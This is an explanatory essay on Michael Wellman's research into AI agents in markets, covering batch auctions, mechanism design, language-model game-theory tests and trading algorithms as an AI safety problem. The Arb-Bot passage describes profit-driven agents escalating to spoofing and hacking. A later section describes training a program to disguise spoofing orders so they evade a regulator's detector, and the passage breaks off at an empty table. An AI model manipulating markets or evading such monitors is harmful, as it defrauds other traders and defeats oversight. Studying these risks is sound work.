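# Michael Wellman on AI Agents in the Economy, Safety and Regulation

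## From rational agents to automated markets, 1995 to 2014

Michael Wellman is a computer scientist who studies what happens when artificial intelligence (AI) systems make economic decisions, such as bidding in an auction or trading shares. He earned a doctorate in AI from MIT in 1988, then worked as a researcher in the US Air Force, as he recounted in his *Written Testimony before the US Senate Committee on Banking* (2023). He has taught at the University of Michigan since 1992. His work on markets, safety and law is based on a few ideas from economics, the first of which is the rational agent.

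A rational agent picks the best available action given its beliefs and preferences. Suppose a trader believes that a share has a 60% chance of gaining $2 and a 40% chance of losing $1, and cares only about money. Buying has an expected gain of 0.6 × $2 − 0.4 × $1 = $0.80, so a rational trader buys. Buying is rational even if the belief is mistaken, because rationality only requires that the action fit the belief.

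Where several agents interact, the best action for each depends on what the others do. Economists look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no participant gains by changing only its own strategy. An equilibrium can leave every participant worse off than another outcome would. For example, two trading firms might each earn $10 million a year and have the option of buying a faster data line, which costs $4 million and lets its owner take $6 million from a slower rival. If one firm buys the line, it ends up with $12 million and the other with $4 million. If both buy it, neither can take anything from the other and each keeps $6 million. Both buying is the equilibrium, because a firm that gave up its line would drop to $4 million, even though each firm would keep $10 million if nobody sold such lines.

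### The economic approach to AI

Wellman made the general case for bringing these ideas into AI in a three-page position paper, *The Economic Approach to Artificial Intelligence*, in the September 1995 issue of *ACM Computing Surveys*. He set out three premises of economics and argued that AI researchers were already adopting them, often without noticing.

The first premise is that the basic problem is allocating resources. A computer that decides to do one thing uses time and attention that it could have used for another. Wellman admitted that this is close to a tautology, because any decision fits this description. The premise is useful because it forces a designer to write down the alternatives and how much better one is than another. Classical AI planning programs pursued goals that they either reached or missed, so they had trouble with uncertainty and had no principled way to accept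 a slightly worse result that used far fewer resources.

The second is that it helps to model behaviour as rational. Here Wellman built on the AI pioneer Allen Newell, who had proposed in 1982 that researchers interpret a machine by attributing knowledge and goals to it and predicting that it will act on them. Newell's rule was that an agent selects an action if it knows the action will lead to one of its goals. Wellman thought this too crude, because it left the choice between partly satisfied goals to ad hoc additions. A designer needs a rule that ties beliefs, graded preferences and actions together consistently. (He and David Parkes returned to this premise in a 2015 review in *Science*.)

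The third premise is that authority and activity may be decentralised. Economists have to assume this, because human brains are separate and communicate slowly and with errors. Computer scientists can often build one central controller, and Wellman conceded that the case for decentralisation is less obvious for them. But software was spreading across networks, and programs were starting to act for different owners. Designers therefore had to choose the rules of interaction as well as the programs. Economists call this mechanism design, which means choosing rules so that self-interested participants produce a desired result. A designer who controls only one program must prepare it for the rules it will meet, which Wellman thought would often be those of a market.

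The paper contains no experiment. Wellman claimed only that economics helps to formulate the questions about AI's problems, not that it has all the answers.

### Turning to finance

For years his group tested such ideas on auctions and electronic commerce but stayed away from financial markets, the largest automated markets. In *AI in Financial Markets*, an interview with the finance-software company Hyperbots, Wellman said that they had "purposefully avoided" finance because it was a secretive and powerful world, and because they were unlikely to beat the market and weren't aiming to. Around 2009, after the financial crisis, scandals over algorithmic trading reached the news, and he decided that computer scientists ought to help explain what the algorithms were doing. He also thought trading had become the first major use of autonomous agents, meaning programs that perceive their surroundings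 and act towards goals without a person approving each action. These programs made money by reacting faster than people can, so they couldn't wait for approval.

Most exchanges use a limit order book. A limit order is an offer to buy or sell at a stated price or better, and the book is the list of unfilled limit orders. The highest offer to buy in the book is the bid, the lowest offer to sell is the ask, and the gap between them is the spread. In continuous trading, the exchange checks each new order against the book as it arrives. If it finds a match, the trade happens immediately at the price of the order already in the book.

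The same share now trades on two exchanges, North and South, each with a bid of $20.00 and an ask of $20.10. Ana sends North an order to sell at $20.02. Nobody there will pay that much, so her order waits and becomes North's new ask. A few milliseconds later Ben, whose home exchange is South, wants to buy at up to $20.08. The public price feed still shows a best ask of $20.10 on both exchanges, so his broker leaves the order at South, where it becomes the new bid. A fast trader with direct connections to both exchanges buys from Ana at $20.02, sells to Ben at $20.08 and keeps six cents. With an up-to-date feed, Ben's broker would have sent his order to North, and he would have bought from Ana at $20.02.

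This is latency arbitrage, which means profiting from seeing and acting on a price change slightly sooner than other traders. US rules require brokers to route orders by a consolidated public quote, which takes time to compute. A firm that computes it sooner knows what the public price is about to be, and a still faster firm can beat that one. In *Autonomous Agents in Financial Markets* (2016), a slide talk, Wellman described traders who saw an order arrive at one New Jersey exchange and raced it to two others, over a gap of about 200 microseconds. In continuous trading, any head start can matter, however small, so the firms in the data-line example keep buying faster lines.

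### Clearing once a second

Wellman proposed a remedy in a blog post of 30 July 2009, "Countering High-Frequency Trading". The exchange would collect orders and clear them together about once a second. Economists now call this a frequent batch auction or a frequent call market. If Ana and Ben send their orders to one such market, the sequence changes:

1. Ana's offer to sell at $20.02 arrives 0.200 seconds into the interval. The exchange keeps it sealed.
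2. Ben's offer to buy at $20.08 arrives at 0.203 seconds, also sealed. The fast trader sees neither order and has nothing to react to.
3. At 1.000 seconds the exchange ranks all the buy orders from the highest price down and all the sell orders from the lowest up, and pairs them until the prices no longer meet.
4. Every matched order trades at one price. If Ana and Ben are the only match and the exchange uses the midpoint, that price is $20.05.
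5. The exchange publishes the result to everyone at the same moment.

Ana and Ben keep the six cents, three each. Speed still has a little value at the end of an interval, when news may reach a fast trader in time for the current auction but a slow one only in time for the next. *Libra* (2019), a paper on fair order matching, gives the slower trader's probability of capturing an opportunity as ½ × (L − d)/L, where L is the length of the interval and d is that trader's lag. With a one-millisecond lag, the probability is 25% for a two-millisecond interval and 49.95% for a one-second interval. In the one-second case the two traders' chances are nearly equal, so it is no longer worth spending a fortune to be a millisecond faster.

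Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013) reached the same design in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, which proposed auctions at intervals of, for example, one second. They published the argument in a leading economics journal in 2015. They started from a different weakness, which exists even on a single exchange. When public news moves a share's value, a market maker (a firm that continually offers both to buy and to sell) must withdraw its outdated prices before someone trades against them. If N equally fast firms react, the exchange processes the market maker's message first only one time in N. Market makers cover the expected loss by charging everybody a wider spread. J. Doyne Farmer and Spyros Skouras also proposed frequent, sealed auctions in a study for the UK government.

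### The two-market model

This kind of reasoning shows who gains from speed, but not whether the market as a whole loses. Wellman and Elaine Wah, a doctoral candidate at Michigan, studied that question with an agent-based simulation, a computer model in which many programmed traders interact under market rules. Historical data could not have answered it because they don't show how the same orders would have fared under other rules. Their 2013 conference paper accompanied a letter that Wah, Barr and colleagues (2013) sent to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a US regulator.

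The model has one security, two continuous exchanges and a public quote that lags by up to one second. In each run 250 ordinary traders arrive, one every 13 to 14 milliseconds on average, and each tries to trade a single unit. These "zero-intelligence" traders each draw a private value for the security, buy or sell on a coin flip and ask for a random profit margin. An infinitely fast arbitrageur trades whenever the two exchanges' prices cross by enough. Wah and Wellman ran each delay setting 200 times, with and without the arbitrageur. They also fed the same streams of orders to a single continuous exchange and to a single call market that cleared at intervals equal to the delay.

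They scored each market by total surplus. A buyer who values the unit at v and pays p gains v − p, and a seller who values it at w gains p − w. These gains add up to v − w, so the price cancels out and the surplus depends only on who trades with whom. They also cut each gain by about 45% for every second a trader waited, a deliberately harsh penalty that favours continuous trading.

The arbitrageur lowered total surplus even with its own profits included, so other traders lost more than it gained. This happened because a continuous market matches a buyer and seller as soon as their prices allow, even if a better match is about to arrive. Suppose a buyer who values a share at $21 is waiting, and a seller who values it at $20.50 arrives just before one who values it at $19. A continuous market matches the buyer with the first seller for a gain of 50 cents, leaving the $19 seller without a partner.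 A call market collects all three orders before trading and matches the buyer with the $19 seller for a gain of $2. Splitting trade between two exchanges happened to prevent some of the inefficient matches, but the arbitrageur made them possible again.

The call market beat the two exchanges with an arbitrageur at every interval tested from 100 to 900 milliseconds, and did best at 200. At one second the difference was no longer significant. The letter to the regulator nevertheless describes a one-second market as raising surplus "even when surplus is discounted steeply", which is more than the paper's table supports. The paper also concludes that the arbitrageur brought no offsetting benefit, although its results section reports slightly faster trades and prices closer to underlying value. Wah and colleagues were more careful about policy in the letter. They endorsed call markets and asked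 regulators to remove legal obstacles to them, but said they knew too little about costs and benefits to recommend a mandate.

The main weakness of Wah and Wellman's simulations is their reliance on zero-intelligence traders. Duffin and Cartlidge (2019), in *Agent-Based Model Exploration of Latency Arbitrage in Fragmented Financial Markets*, replicated the results and then found that they depended on the range of profit margins the traders ask for. When they substituted traders that adjust their margins to recent prices using a simple learning rule, both conclusions were reversed. The arbitrageur helped fragmented markets, and call auctions did not improve efficiency. Wah and Wellman's later version, *Latency arbitrage in fragmented markets*, covers many combinations of strategies and compares markets at Nash equilibrium, where the arbitrageur still reduces surplus. This answers the complaint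 that the margins were arbitrary, but the paper does not test traders who learn as they trade. The simulations therefore do not settle how large the arbitrageur's effect is, or perhaps even whether it is harmful or beneficial.

### Objections and the evidence from Taiwan

Some critics doubted that the race was worth stopping. In 2009 the economics blogger Michael Giberson agreed in *We Can "Cure" High Frequency Trading* that a periodic call market would end it, but he thought it was a matter for exchanges to manage and probably not a public policy problem. Wellman's slides also list greater stability as a potential benefit of call markets, but *From Walras' auctioneer to continuous time double auctions* (2015), a theoretical study of supply and demand, found that call markets would do little for stability unless they cleared about once an hour.

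Delay is the more serious drawback. No price can form between auctions. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, cites work by Songzi Du and Haoxiang Zhu showing that when news comes at unpredictable times, the best trading frequency is far higher than the rate at which news arrives. In her own model, presented in *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (2026), forced waiting is a main reason batch auctions do worse than continuous exchanges. How much this matters at Wellman's intervals depends on how much an investor loses by waiting half a second, and most people lose very little.

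The best real-world evidence comes from the Taiwan Stock Exchange, which on 23 March 2020 replaced auctions every five seconds with continuous trading. Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021), in *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, compared its 100 largest stocks with similar Korean ones, partly to separate the effect of the change from that of the pandemic's onset. Market makers' losses to better-informed or faster traders rose by 36.4%, as Budish and his co-authors had predicted. Other components of trading cost fell, so the overall cost rose by only 5.1%. For the less traded stocks in the sample, the two effects cancelled out. Measures of how well prices reflected information gave mixed results.

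Two other studies of the same switch favour continuous trading. According to The TRADE, Citadel Securities' *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) found narrower spreads and better liquidity after the switch, but the firm is a market maker with a stake in the answer. Yi-Tsung Lee, Roberto Riccò and Kai Wang, whose 2026 paper Aldridge summarises, found clear improvements for small and mid-sized companies and little change in the efficiency of large companies' prices. They also found that faster traders took more of the gains and individual investors in smaller stocks lost more.

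Together, the two academic studies suggest that batching protects investors in heavily traded stocks but has some disadvantage in thinly traded ones. Neither tests Wellman's proposal directly. The five-second interval is ten times the half-second he gave as an example in 2023, and Taiwan's trading was concentrated on one exchange, so the cross-exchange arbitrage in his model hardly arose.

Major exchanges have not adopted the design, according to *Minimalist Market Design* (2024). Indriawan and colleagues suggest this is because exchanges earn their money from trading volume, which rose in Taiwan after the switch to continuous trading. That incentive also weakens Giberson's case for leaving the matter to the exchanges. Periodic auctions have grown in Europe, but alongside continuous markets. A 2019 review by the European regulator found that 99.9% of orders in these auctions were pegged to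 prices set elsewhere, so the auctions' growth is not evidence that batch auctions can set prices on their own.

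## The 2015 Science review: designing rules for an economy of AIs

Twenty years after his position paper, Wellman made the case again with David Parkes, a Harvard computer scientist who works on market design. In *Economic reasoning and artificial intelligence* (2015), they described AI research as an attempt to build a synthetic *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational person of textbook economics. They called the result *machina economicus*, an AI close enough to a rational agent for economists to analyse it as one.

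Such an agent needs preferences, usually its owner's. In *The unintended consequences of rationality*, a Harvard SEAS interview from the day the review appeared, Parkes gave the example of house-hunting. An AI could show a buyer two houses at a time, ask which is better, and stop when it had enough information to draw up a shortlist or even buy a house. It could also infer preferences from its owner's behavior, though this only works if the owner's choices reflect what the owner really wants.

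The review warned that giving an agent the designer's own goal as its reward is often a mistake when the agent has limited foresight or computing power. Suppose a designer wants a robot to gather as much food as possible, but the robot can plan only two moves ahead. A small pile of food lies one move away and a large pile lies six moves away. If the reward is food alone, the robot keeps returning to the small pile, because nothing within two moves looks better. If the designer adds a bonus for entering unfamiliar places, the robot explores, finds the large pile and gathers more. The designer doesn't care about unfamiliar places, but the bonus makes up for the robot's short planning horizon. A robot that knew the map and could plan six moves ahead wouldn't need it.

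An agent that buys, sells or sets prices also has to predict other agents, which are trying to predict it. Parkes's example of success was poker, where researchers had just solved a restricted version, with two players and fixed bet sizes, after decades of work. It is much easier for such agents to fail. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard's David Parkes on artificial intelligence and economic reasoning* describes a 2011 price war between two sellers' programs that drove an out-of-print book about flies to $23 million on Amazon. One program priced the book just below its rival, and the other priced it about 27% above, so every round pushed both prices up.

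No single designer controls all these agents, so Parkes and Wellman turned to mechanism design, as Wellman had in 1995. They thought the theory might suit machines better than people, because machines might come closer to the rationality it assumes.

### A mediator for the Prisoner's Dilemma

One of the review's examples starts from the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 4 each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, it gets 6 and the other gets 0. Each agent gets more by defecting whatever the other does (6 against 4, or 1 against 0), so two rational agents defect and end up with 1 each. The trading firms that both bought faster data lines were in the same position.

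The game can also include a mediator, a trusted program that either agent may authorise to play for it. Everyone knows the mediator's rule in advance. If both agents authorise it, it cooperates for both, and if only one does, it defects for that one. Each pair of payoffs below lists the row agent's first.

| | Cooperate | Defect | Authorise |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 4, 4 | 0, 6 | 0, 6 |
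| **Defect** | 6, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Authorise** | 6, 0 | 1, 1 | 4, 4 |

Authorising the mediator earns more than cooperating in every column. Compared with defecting, it earns the same in the first two columns (6 and 1) and more in the third (4 instead of 1), so it weakly dominates defecting. Both agents authorising is a Nash equilibrium, because an agent that switched alone would drop from 4 to 1 by defecting or to 0 by cooperating. Both defecting is also a Nash equilibrium, because an agent that alone switched to authorising would still earn 1.

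How much this matters depends on what the agents expect. If an agent thinks the other will authorise with probability *p*, authorising is worth 3*p* more than defecting, so even a small chance makes authorising the better choice. But if using the mediator lowers the agent's payoff by 0.3, authorising is better only when the agent believes *p* is above 10%.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested mediators on six language models in four dilemmas of this kind. They told each model to maximise its own points, and had the models propose mediators and vote for one. On a payoff scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates), the models averaged 0.07 without any mechanism and 0.70 with a mediator. When the researchers simulated users moving to whichever models did best, the score with a mediator rose to 1.00. Universal defection was still an equilibrium, but capable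 models mostly avoided it. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, performed worst. It sometimes chose at random to "stay unpredictable", even after recognising that one action was dominant.

### Truthful bidding and search advertising

The review's main historical example is the auction for ads beside search results. Suppose a results page has two ad slots, and the top one gets 100 clicks a day while the lower one gets 80. A click is worth $10 to an advertiser called Alder, $8 to Birch and $2 to Cedar, who bids $2.

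Overture, an early seller of search advertising, generally ran first-price auctions, in which advertisers paid what they bid for each click. Birch bids $2.01 to take the lower slot from Cedar, and Alder bids $2.02 for the top slot. Birch then bids $2.03, and the two keep outbidding each other by a cent. When Alder reaches $3.20, Birch would have to bid $3.21 for the top slot, for a profit of 100 × $4.79 = $479.00. It would make slightly more in the lower slot at $2.01, 80 × $5.99 = $479.20, so it drops back to that bid. Alder drops to $2.02, and the bidding war starts again. Advertisers wrote robots to bid this way, and according to Harvard Magazine the constant rebidding overloaded the search engines' systems.

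Search engines switched to charging each advertiser the next-highest bid. Alder's own bid then no longer sets its price, so lowering the bid by a cent gains nothing, and the cycles settled down. But *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction* (Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2006) showed that truth-telling is not in general an equilibrium of this format. If all three advertisers bid their true values, Alder pays $8 a click for the top slot and earns 100 × $2 = $200. If it bids $7 instead, it gets the lower slot at Cedar's $2 and earns 80 × $8 = $640.

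A mechanism is incentive compatible if reporting truthfully is an equilibrium. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction achieves this by charging each winner the value that the other bidders lose because it takes part. Without Alder, Birch would move up and gain 20 clicks worth $160, and Cedar would get 80 clicks worth $160. Alder therefore pays $320 for the top slot and earns $1,000 − $320 = $680. If it bid low to get the lower slot, it would earn $640, so it does best by bidding its true value of $10.

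By the revelation principle, if a mechanism produces an outcome in equilibrium, some incentive-compatible mechanism also produces it, so a designer can always look for a truthful one. In a first-price auction for one item between two bidders, whose values are equally likely to lie anywhere from $0 to $10, each bids half its value in equilibrium, so a bidder with a value of $8 bids $4. If the auctioneer adds a proxy that takes each bidder's reported value and bids half of it, reporting $8 produces the $4 bid that was already best, while reporting $6 produces a $3 bid, which the bidder could have made before and had no reason to make. The same construction works for any mechanism that has an equilibrium.

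Parkes described internet advertising as an example of this theory in practice, because advertisers state their budgets and goals and the search engine's algorithms bid for them. *Efficiency of the Generalized Second-Price Auction for Value Maximizers* (2023) puts automated bidding at more than 80% of online advertising traffic. The principle assumes that the proxy serves the bidder faithfully, but here the search engine both runs the proxy and collects the advertisers' payments.

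After the review appeared, Google moved its advertising exchange from second-price to first-price auctions in 2019 and completed the same switch for AdSense, its service for website owners, in November 2021. These auctions mostly sell space on other companies' sites and apps. When Google announced the 2019 change in *Simplifying programmatic*, it said that search advertising would stay as it was. The review's account of search therefore still holds, but its lesson doesn't apply to all advertising.

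One reason is competition between the sellers. *Why Do Competitive Markets Converge to First-Price Auctions?* (2020) models exchanges that each choose their own auction rules. If any exchanges aren't using first-price rules, at least one of them can win a larger share of the revenue by switching. The only equilibrium is for every exchange to use first-price rules, even though total revenue is the same whatever rules they use.

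The other reason is that many bidding programs maximise the total value they win, as long as it at least covers what they spend. If such a program wins a click worth $10 for $4, it has $6 to spare, so it will pay up to $11 for a click worth $5, which a profit-maximiser would never do. Truthful bidding in a second-price auction is then no longer its best policy. *Vulnerabilities of Single-Round Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* (2022) finds that when bidders have return-on-investment limits, the advantage of second-price auctions over first-price auctions is in many respects reversed. A mechanism can therefore fail even when the machines using it optimise well, if its designer assumed the wrong objective.

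### False names and reputations

Parkes and Wellman also expected AIs to exploit how easily a program can change its identity. In false-name bidding, one bidder pretends to be several. Suppose a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction sells two licences that are useful only as a pair. One firm values the pair at $10 and a second values it at $8, so the first should win. The second firm enters under two names and bids $9 for each licence. Its bids total $18 and win. Under each name, it pays only the loss that bid causes the other bidders, which is $10 − $9 = $1. It therefore gets the pair for $2, even though the first firm values the pair more.

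Reputation systems have a similar weakness, because an agent that cheats can escape its bad record by returning under a new name. A market can require deposits from newcomers or make them earn trust slowly, but these measures also burden honest newcomers. Agents may also give feedback strategically, for example by criticizing a competitor unfairly or by praising a partner in exchange for praise.

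Reputation may work poorly even when nobody can change names. In Tewolde and colleagues' tests, where identities were fixed, it was the least effective mechanism. The models scored 0.32 when they saw a partner's recent record, and 0.23 when they also saw the records of that partner's earlier partners.

The review left open whether such infrastructure can work without legal systems. Hadfield and Koh (2025) give reasons to doubt it in *An Economy of AI Agents*. They point out that even private institutions such as credit-rating agencies depend on legally defined identities, and that AI agents have no equivalent registration. They also cite a model by Harry Pei in which traders can tamper with their own records, and cooperation always breaks down if the traders are long-lived. Registration would make false names harder to use, but it would not settle who pays when a registered agent does harm,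 a question Wellman took up later.

### Objections and replies

Parkes acknowledged that AIs will never be perfectly rational, because some problems are too hard for any computer to solve optimally. He added that AIs may depart from rationality in their own ways, and that *machina economicus* may need its own economic theories. The review claims only that these tools become useful if AIs come close enough to rationality. It doesn't define "close enough", and the auctions above show that a small difference in objectives can matter a great deal.

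Agents might also fail to reach an equilibrium. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) proves that agents who learn to forecast their opponents and respond well to the forecasts eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium in an endlessly repeated game, though this may take too long for a real market. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) found that language-model agents tended to cooperate instead of converging to equilibrium when their prompts covered several rounds and said the game was not zero-sum. But cooperation can itself be an equilibrium when players don't know which round is the last, so this finding doesn't clearly refute the first. Parkes's own answer was to choose rules that simplify the reasoning. In an auction where honesty is best whatever the others do, a bidder doesn't need to predict them.

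Gregory Daneke, an emeritus business professor at Arizona State University, objected to the whole project in *Machina-economicus or homo-complexicus* (2020). He argues that critics discredited the idea of the perfectly rational person decades ago, and that machine models will help mainstream economists revive it. He prefers complexity economics, which treats an economy as a system that is rarely at rest, full of varied people who learn, follow norms and sometimes care about each other. Bubbles and crashes may be normal in such a system. He accuses Parkes and Wellman of believing that neither AI nor economics needs significant change.

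That charge is unfair. Parkes and Wellman anticipate rules "quite distinct from those tailored for people" in their abstract, and Wellman builds his market simulations from many simple traders, much as Daneke recommends. Daneke's point about disequilibrium is stronger, because equilibrium analysis reveals little about how a market behaves before it reaches equilibrium, and the pricing programs behind the $23 million book weren't moving toward one.

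Mechanism design also takes the designer's objective as given. Parkes conceded that a society would first have to agree on what counts as the right outcome, such as a fair one or one that maximises welfare, and might need new laws.

### How rational are current AI agents?

The evidence Hadfield and Koh surveyed in September 2025 was mixed. Several experiments had found language models choosing as if they maximised expected utility. In other tests, the best model of 2024 scored only 33% better than guessing on economic reasoning in strategic settings, and almost all models did barely better than guessing at profit maximisation. Hadfield and Koh also doubted that the models had stable preferences, and warned that findings about one generation might not hold for the next.

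The older findings on strategic skill are already out of date. In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) generated new two-player betting games, so that models could not rely on memorised solutions, and computed exact equilibrium play for 27 of the games. Five frontier models broke even against equilibrium play, while the three weakest lost 0.88 chips a deal. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra chose a move with no expected loss in 99.1% of its decisions.

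Breaking even against an equilibrium opponent is weak evidence of skill, because such an opponent doesn't punish predictability. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock breaks even on average against an opponent who picks at random, but loses every round to one who notices the pattern. The models typically failed to randomise as an equilibrium player would. By a partial measure, an opponent who exploited the top models' errors would gain only about 0.06 chips a deal, so the flaw seems minor in these games. The hardest games were too large to solve.

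Language models differ much more in their preferences than in their skill. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 standard games. In competitive games, the models came close to the theoretical benchmarks, including truthful bidding in Vickrey (single-item second-price) auctions. But in the Prisoner's Dilemma, their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

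In a ten-round game, a purely self-interested player should defect in the last round, because the other player can no longer retaliate. By the same logic, it should defect in every earlier round too. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine but never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57% of final rounds.

This doesn't make Claude irrational, since a rational agent may care about fairness or about the other player's payoff. It does mean that a designer can't predict behaviour from the points alone. Nor can the designer assume that a new version will behave like the old one. Cooperation fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% in GPT-5 Mini. (Affonso writes that a user who upgraded would meet 33 times as much defection, but by these figures defection roughly doubled, from 50% to 94%.)

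Instructions and set-up probably explain part of the variation. Tewolde and colleagues told their models to maximise their own points, and in single-round games every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time, including one of Anthropic's. Agents instructed this way behave much like *machina economicus*, and a mediator is most useful for them.

### From the review to virtual agent economies

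A decade after the review, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, returned to the question of what rules AI agents should trade under in *Virtual Agent Economies*. Like Parkes and Wellman, they want to design the market instead of each agent in it, and they use auctions to do so. In one of their examples, two personal assistants want the same holiday accommodation for the same dates. One gives way and receives a virtual currency, which it can spend later on something its owner cares about more.

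Their agenda is broader and depends less on agents being rational. They expect agents to make things up, flatter their users and fall for manipulation, so they want guardrails in place before trading starts. They propose verifiable credentials as a basis for trust, which is directly relevant to false identities, a concern raised in the review. They also treat legislation and oversight as part of the infrastructure. They worry about inequality because early studies suggest that more capable assistants negotiate better deals for their owners. They would also direct some markets, which they call "mission economies", towards public goals.

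The largest addition is permeability, the degree to which events in the agents' economy can affect the human one. A separate currency or limits on exchange could keep a crash among the agents from spreading. But Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that no single actor controls permeability. A company that isolated its agents might lose business to one that didn't, just as an exchange that kept second-price auctions could lose revenue to exchanges that had dropped them.

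## Trading algorithms as a test case for AI safety, 2015 to 2021

In 2015, Wellman took up trading programs as a problem of AI safety. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, gave $200,000 to his project on AI threats to the financial system. Kumar's (2016) profile for the institute, *AI Researcher Michael Wellman*, reports that he chose the financial system partly because it is heavily automated and easy to disrupt. He was also concerned about far more capable AI, and hoped that regulating existing agents would teach lessons "that we can then later apply when the superintelligence comes along".

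Wellman named four traits that make trading agents hard to control. They respond to information at unprecedented speed, their owners can copy them on a large scale, they act independently, and they adapt to their environment. Speed and independence alone can be costly. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed new software that had passed its safety tests, but the system activated a testing program in place of the live one. The program sent millions of bad orders while the firm struggled to stop it. In 45 minutes Knight lost $440 million, nearly four times its profit for 2011.

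Knight paid for its own mistake, so other firms had good reason not to repeat it. Wellman also worried that agents would learn to manipulate markets. In that case the agent's owner makes money and other people bear the loss, so the owner's self-interest does not prevent it.

### Four levels of arbitrage

Arbitrage means profiting from different prices for the same asset. In June 2016 Wellman gave a talk at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group in Berkeley, in which he described an arbitrage-seeking agent called Arb-Bot. He sorted its possible behaviour into four levels, each more aggressive than the last:

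1. The agent searches passively for price differences and trades on those it finds, as in latency arbitrage.
2. The agent widens price differences by moving the market. One way is spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel, so as to mislead others about supply or demand.
3. The agent creates new opportunities, for example by launching new financial instruments or deliberately splitting trade among more markets.
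4. The agent maliciously subverts the market. Kumar gives the example of hacking accounts to report false events that move prices.

People have already tried the last of these. In 2015 a fake takeover offer for the cosmetics company Avon sent its shares surging. An AI agent would not need ill will to do the same, because an agent told to make money has an incentive to act at every level if it is able to and its objective doesn't penalise the harm. A firm that gives its agent only the goal of profit may therefore get passive arbitrage, which usually brings prices together, or spoofing, which is illegal.

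Wellman proposed building public Arb-Bots that would search for arbitrage opportunities without trading on them, to give early warning of what private programs might be finding. But a public warning could also help would-be manipulators.

Wellman and Uday Rajan, a finance professor at Michigan, developed the argument in "Ethical Issues for Autonomous Trading Agents" (2017). They expected agents to take the initiative at broader levels as they became more competent, and wanted clearer legal and ethical boundaries, with the means to enforce them. In *Ethics and Artificial Intelligence*, their introduction to the journal issue that carried the paper, Boddington, Millican and Wooldridge note that regulators already struggle to tell legitimate innovation from manipulation when the traders are human, and that the distinction often depends on intention. They add that it is unclear what would count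 as intention in an agent whose behaviour is hard to predict. Wellman and Rajan offered finance as a case study for regulating autonomous agents generally. In *Episode #22* (2017) of the podcast Philosophical Disquisitions, they and its host, the philosopher John Danaher, discussed its connection to the problem of controlling AI.

### Two explanations for ultrafast price swings

Wellman's talk also covered price swings that end before a person can react. He cited a 2013 study by Johnson and colleagues that documented 18,520 of them in five years, or roughly 15 per trading day. Johnson's team argued that the swings must come from trading programs interacting with one another. For example, one program sells, a second treats the falling price as a signal to sell too, and the price drops until buyers return. This can happen even if nobody designed either program to cause a crash.

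Golub and colleagues had pointed to a simpler cause in 2012, an order type called an intermarket sweep order. Normally a US exchange may not fill an order at a worse price than another exchange is displaying. A sweep order lifts that restriction, because its sender takes responsibility for the better prices elsewhere. Suppose an exchange has buyers for 1,000 shares at $20.00, 1,000 at $19.90 and 1,000 at $19.70. A single trader's sweep order to sell 3,000 shares trades with all of them at once, so the price falls by 30 cents almost instantly. The price recovers when other traders post new bids.

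The two explanations call for different remedies. If interaction between the programs causes the swings, testing each program alone won't prevent them. If sweep orders are the cause, regulators could simply change the rules for those orders. Both may contribute, and they are hard to tell apart afterwards. Even the cause of the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, a sudden trillion-dollar dip in US stocks, remains disputed. *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Wang and Wellman, 2017) reports that a US regulator blamed significant order imbalances on manipulation by one trader, Navinder Sarao, but that later analysis cast doubt on his role in the crash.

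### Spoofing in a simulated market

Sarao allegedly used spoofing. Wellman's talk included a better-documented example, which the UK's Financial Conduct Authority had reconstructed from the orders of a trader named Coscia. His program placed a real order to buy 17 lots at 115.86. It then offered 261 lots for sale at slightly higher prices, which made supply look plentiful, and other traders sold it the 17 lots. The program cancelled the false offers and reversed the trick. It placed false orders to buy 309 lots, and somebody bought its 17 lots at 115.88. This took 0.609 seconds in total.

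Wang and Wellman built a simulated market to find out when spoofing works. Some traders were zero-intelligence traders, like those in the latency arbitrage model, and ignored the order book. Others used recent orders to estimate the chance that an order at each price would trade, then chose the price with the highest expected gain. The spoofer kept an order to buy 200 units one price step below the best bid. Without that order, each side of the book held about 12 units on average in the market with 28 traders. Wang and Wellman assumed the spoofer could react infinitely fast, so its false orders never traded.

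The traders who used the order book raised their prices and lost more than the zero-intelligence traders gained. The spoofer gained little. Its profit from buying below the security's long-run average value and selling above it rose 2%, from 201.8 without spoofing to 206.1 with it. In a market with 65 traders, the profit rose 9%, from 46.3 to 50.5. When Wang and Wellman let the ordinary traders change strategy in response, fewer of them used the order book. In most settings some still did, because the information was worth having despite the spoofer, and so the market remained open to manipulation.

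An exchange could reduce the risk by hiding part of its order book, an approach Wang, Vorobeychik and Wellman (2018) tested in *A Cloaking Mechanism to Mitigate Market Manipulation*. They found that spoofers who probed for the hidden information spent and risked more than they gained. But honest traders lose that information too. In the 2017 simulations, prices were generally better and gains from trade larger when traders could use the book.

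### Detection and disguise

The alternative is to catch spoofers. Wang and Wellman (2020), in *Market Manipulation*, simulated a contest between a regulator and a spoofer. They trained a detector to distinguish a spoofer's orders from those of a legitimate market maker. They then trained a second program to make the spoofer's orders resemble a market maker's while changing them as little as possible. They trained a new detector on the disguised orders, the second program disguised the orders again, and so on for three rounds. Wang and Wellman put each set of orders back into the simulated market to see how well the spoofing still worked.

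| Strategy | Share of original price effect | Average profit | Caught by the detector it was trained to fool |
|---|---|---|---|
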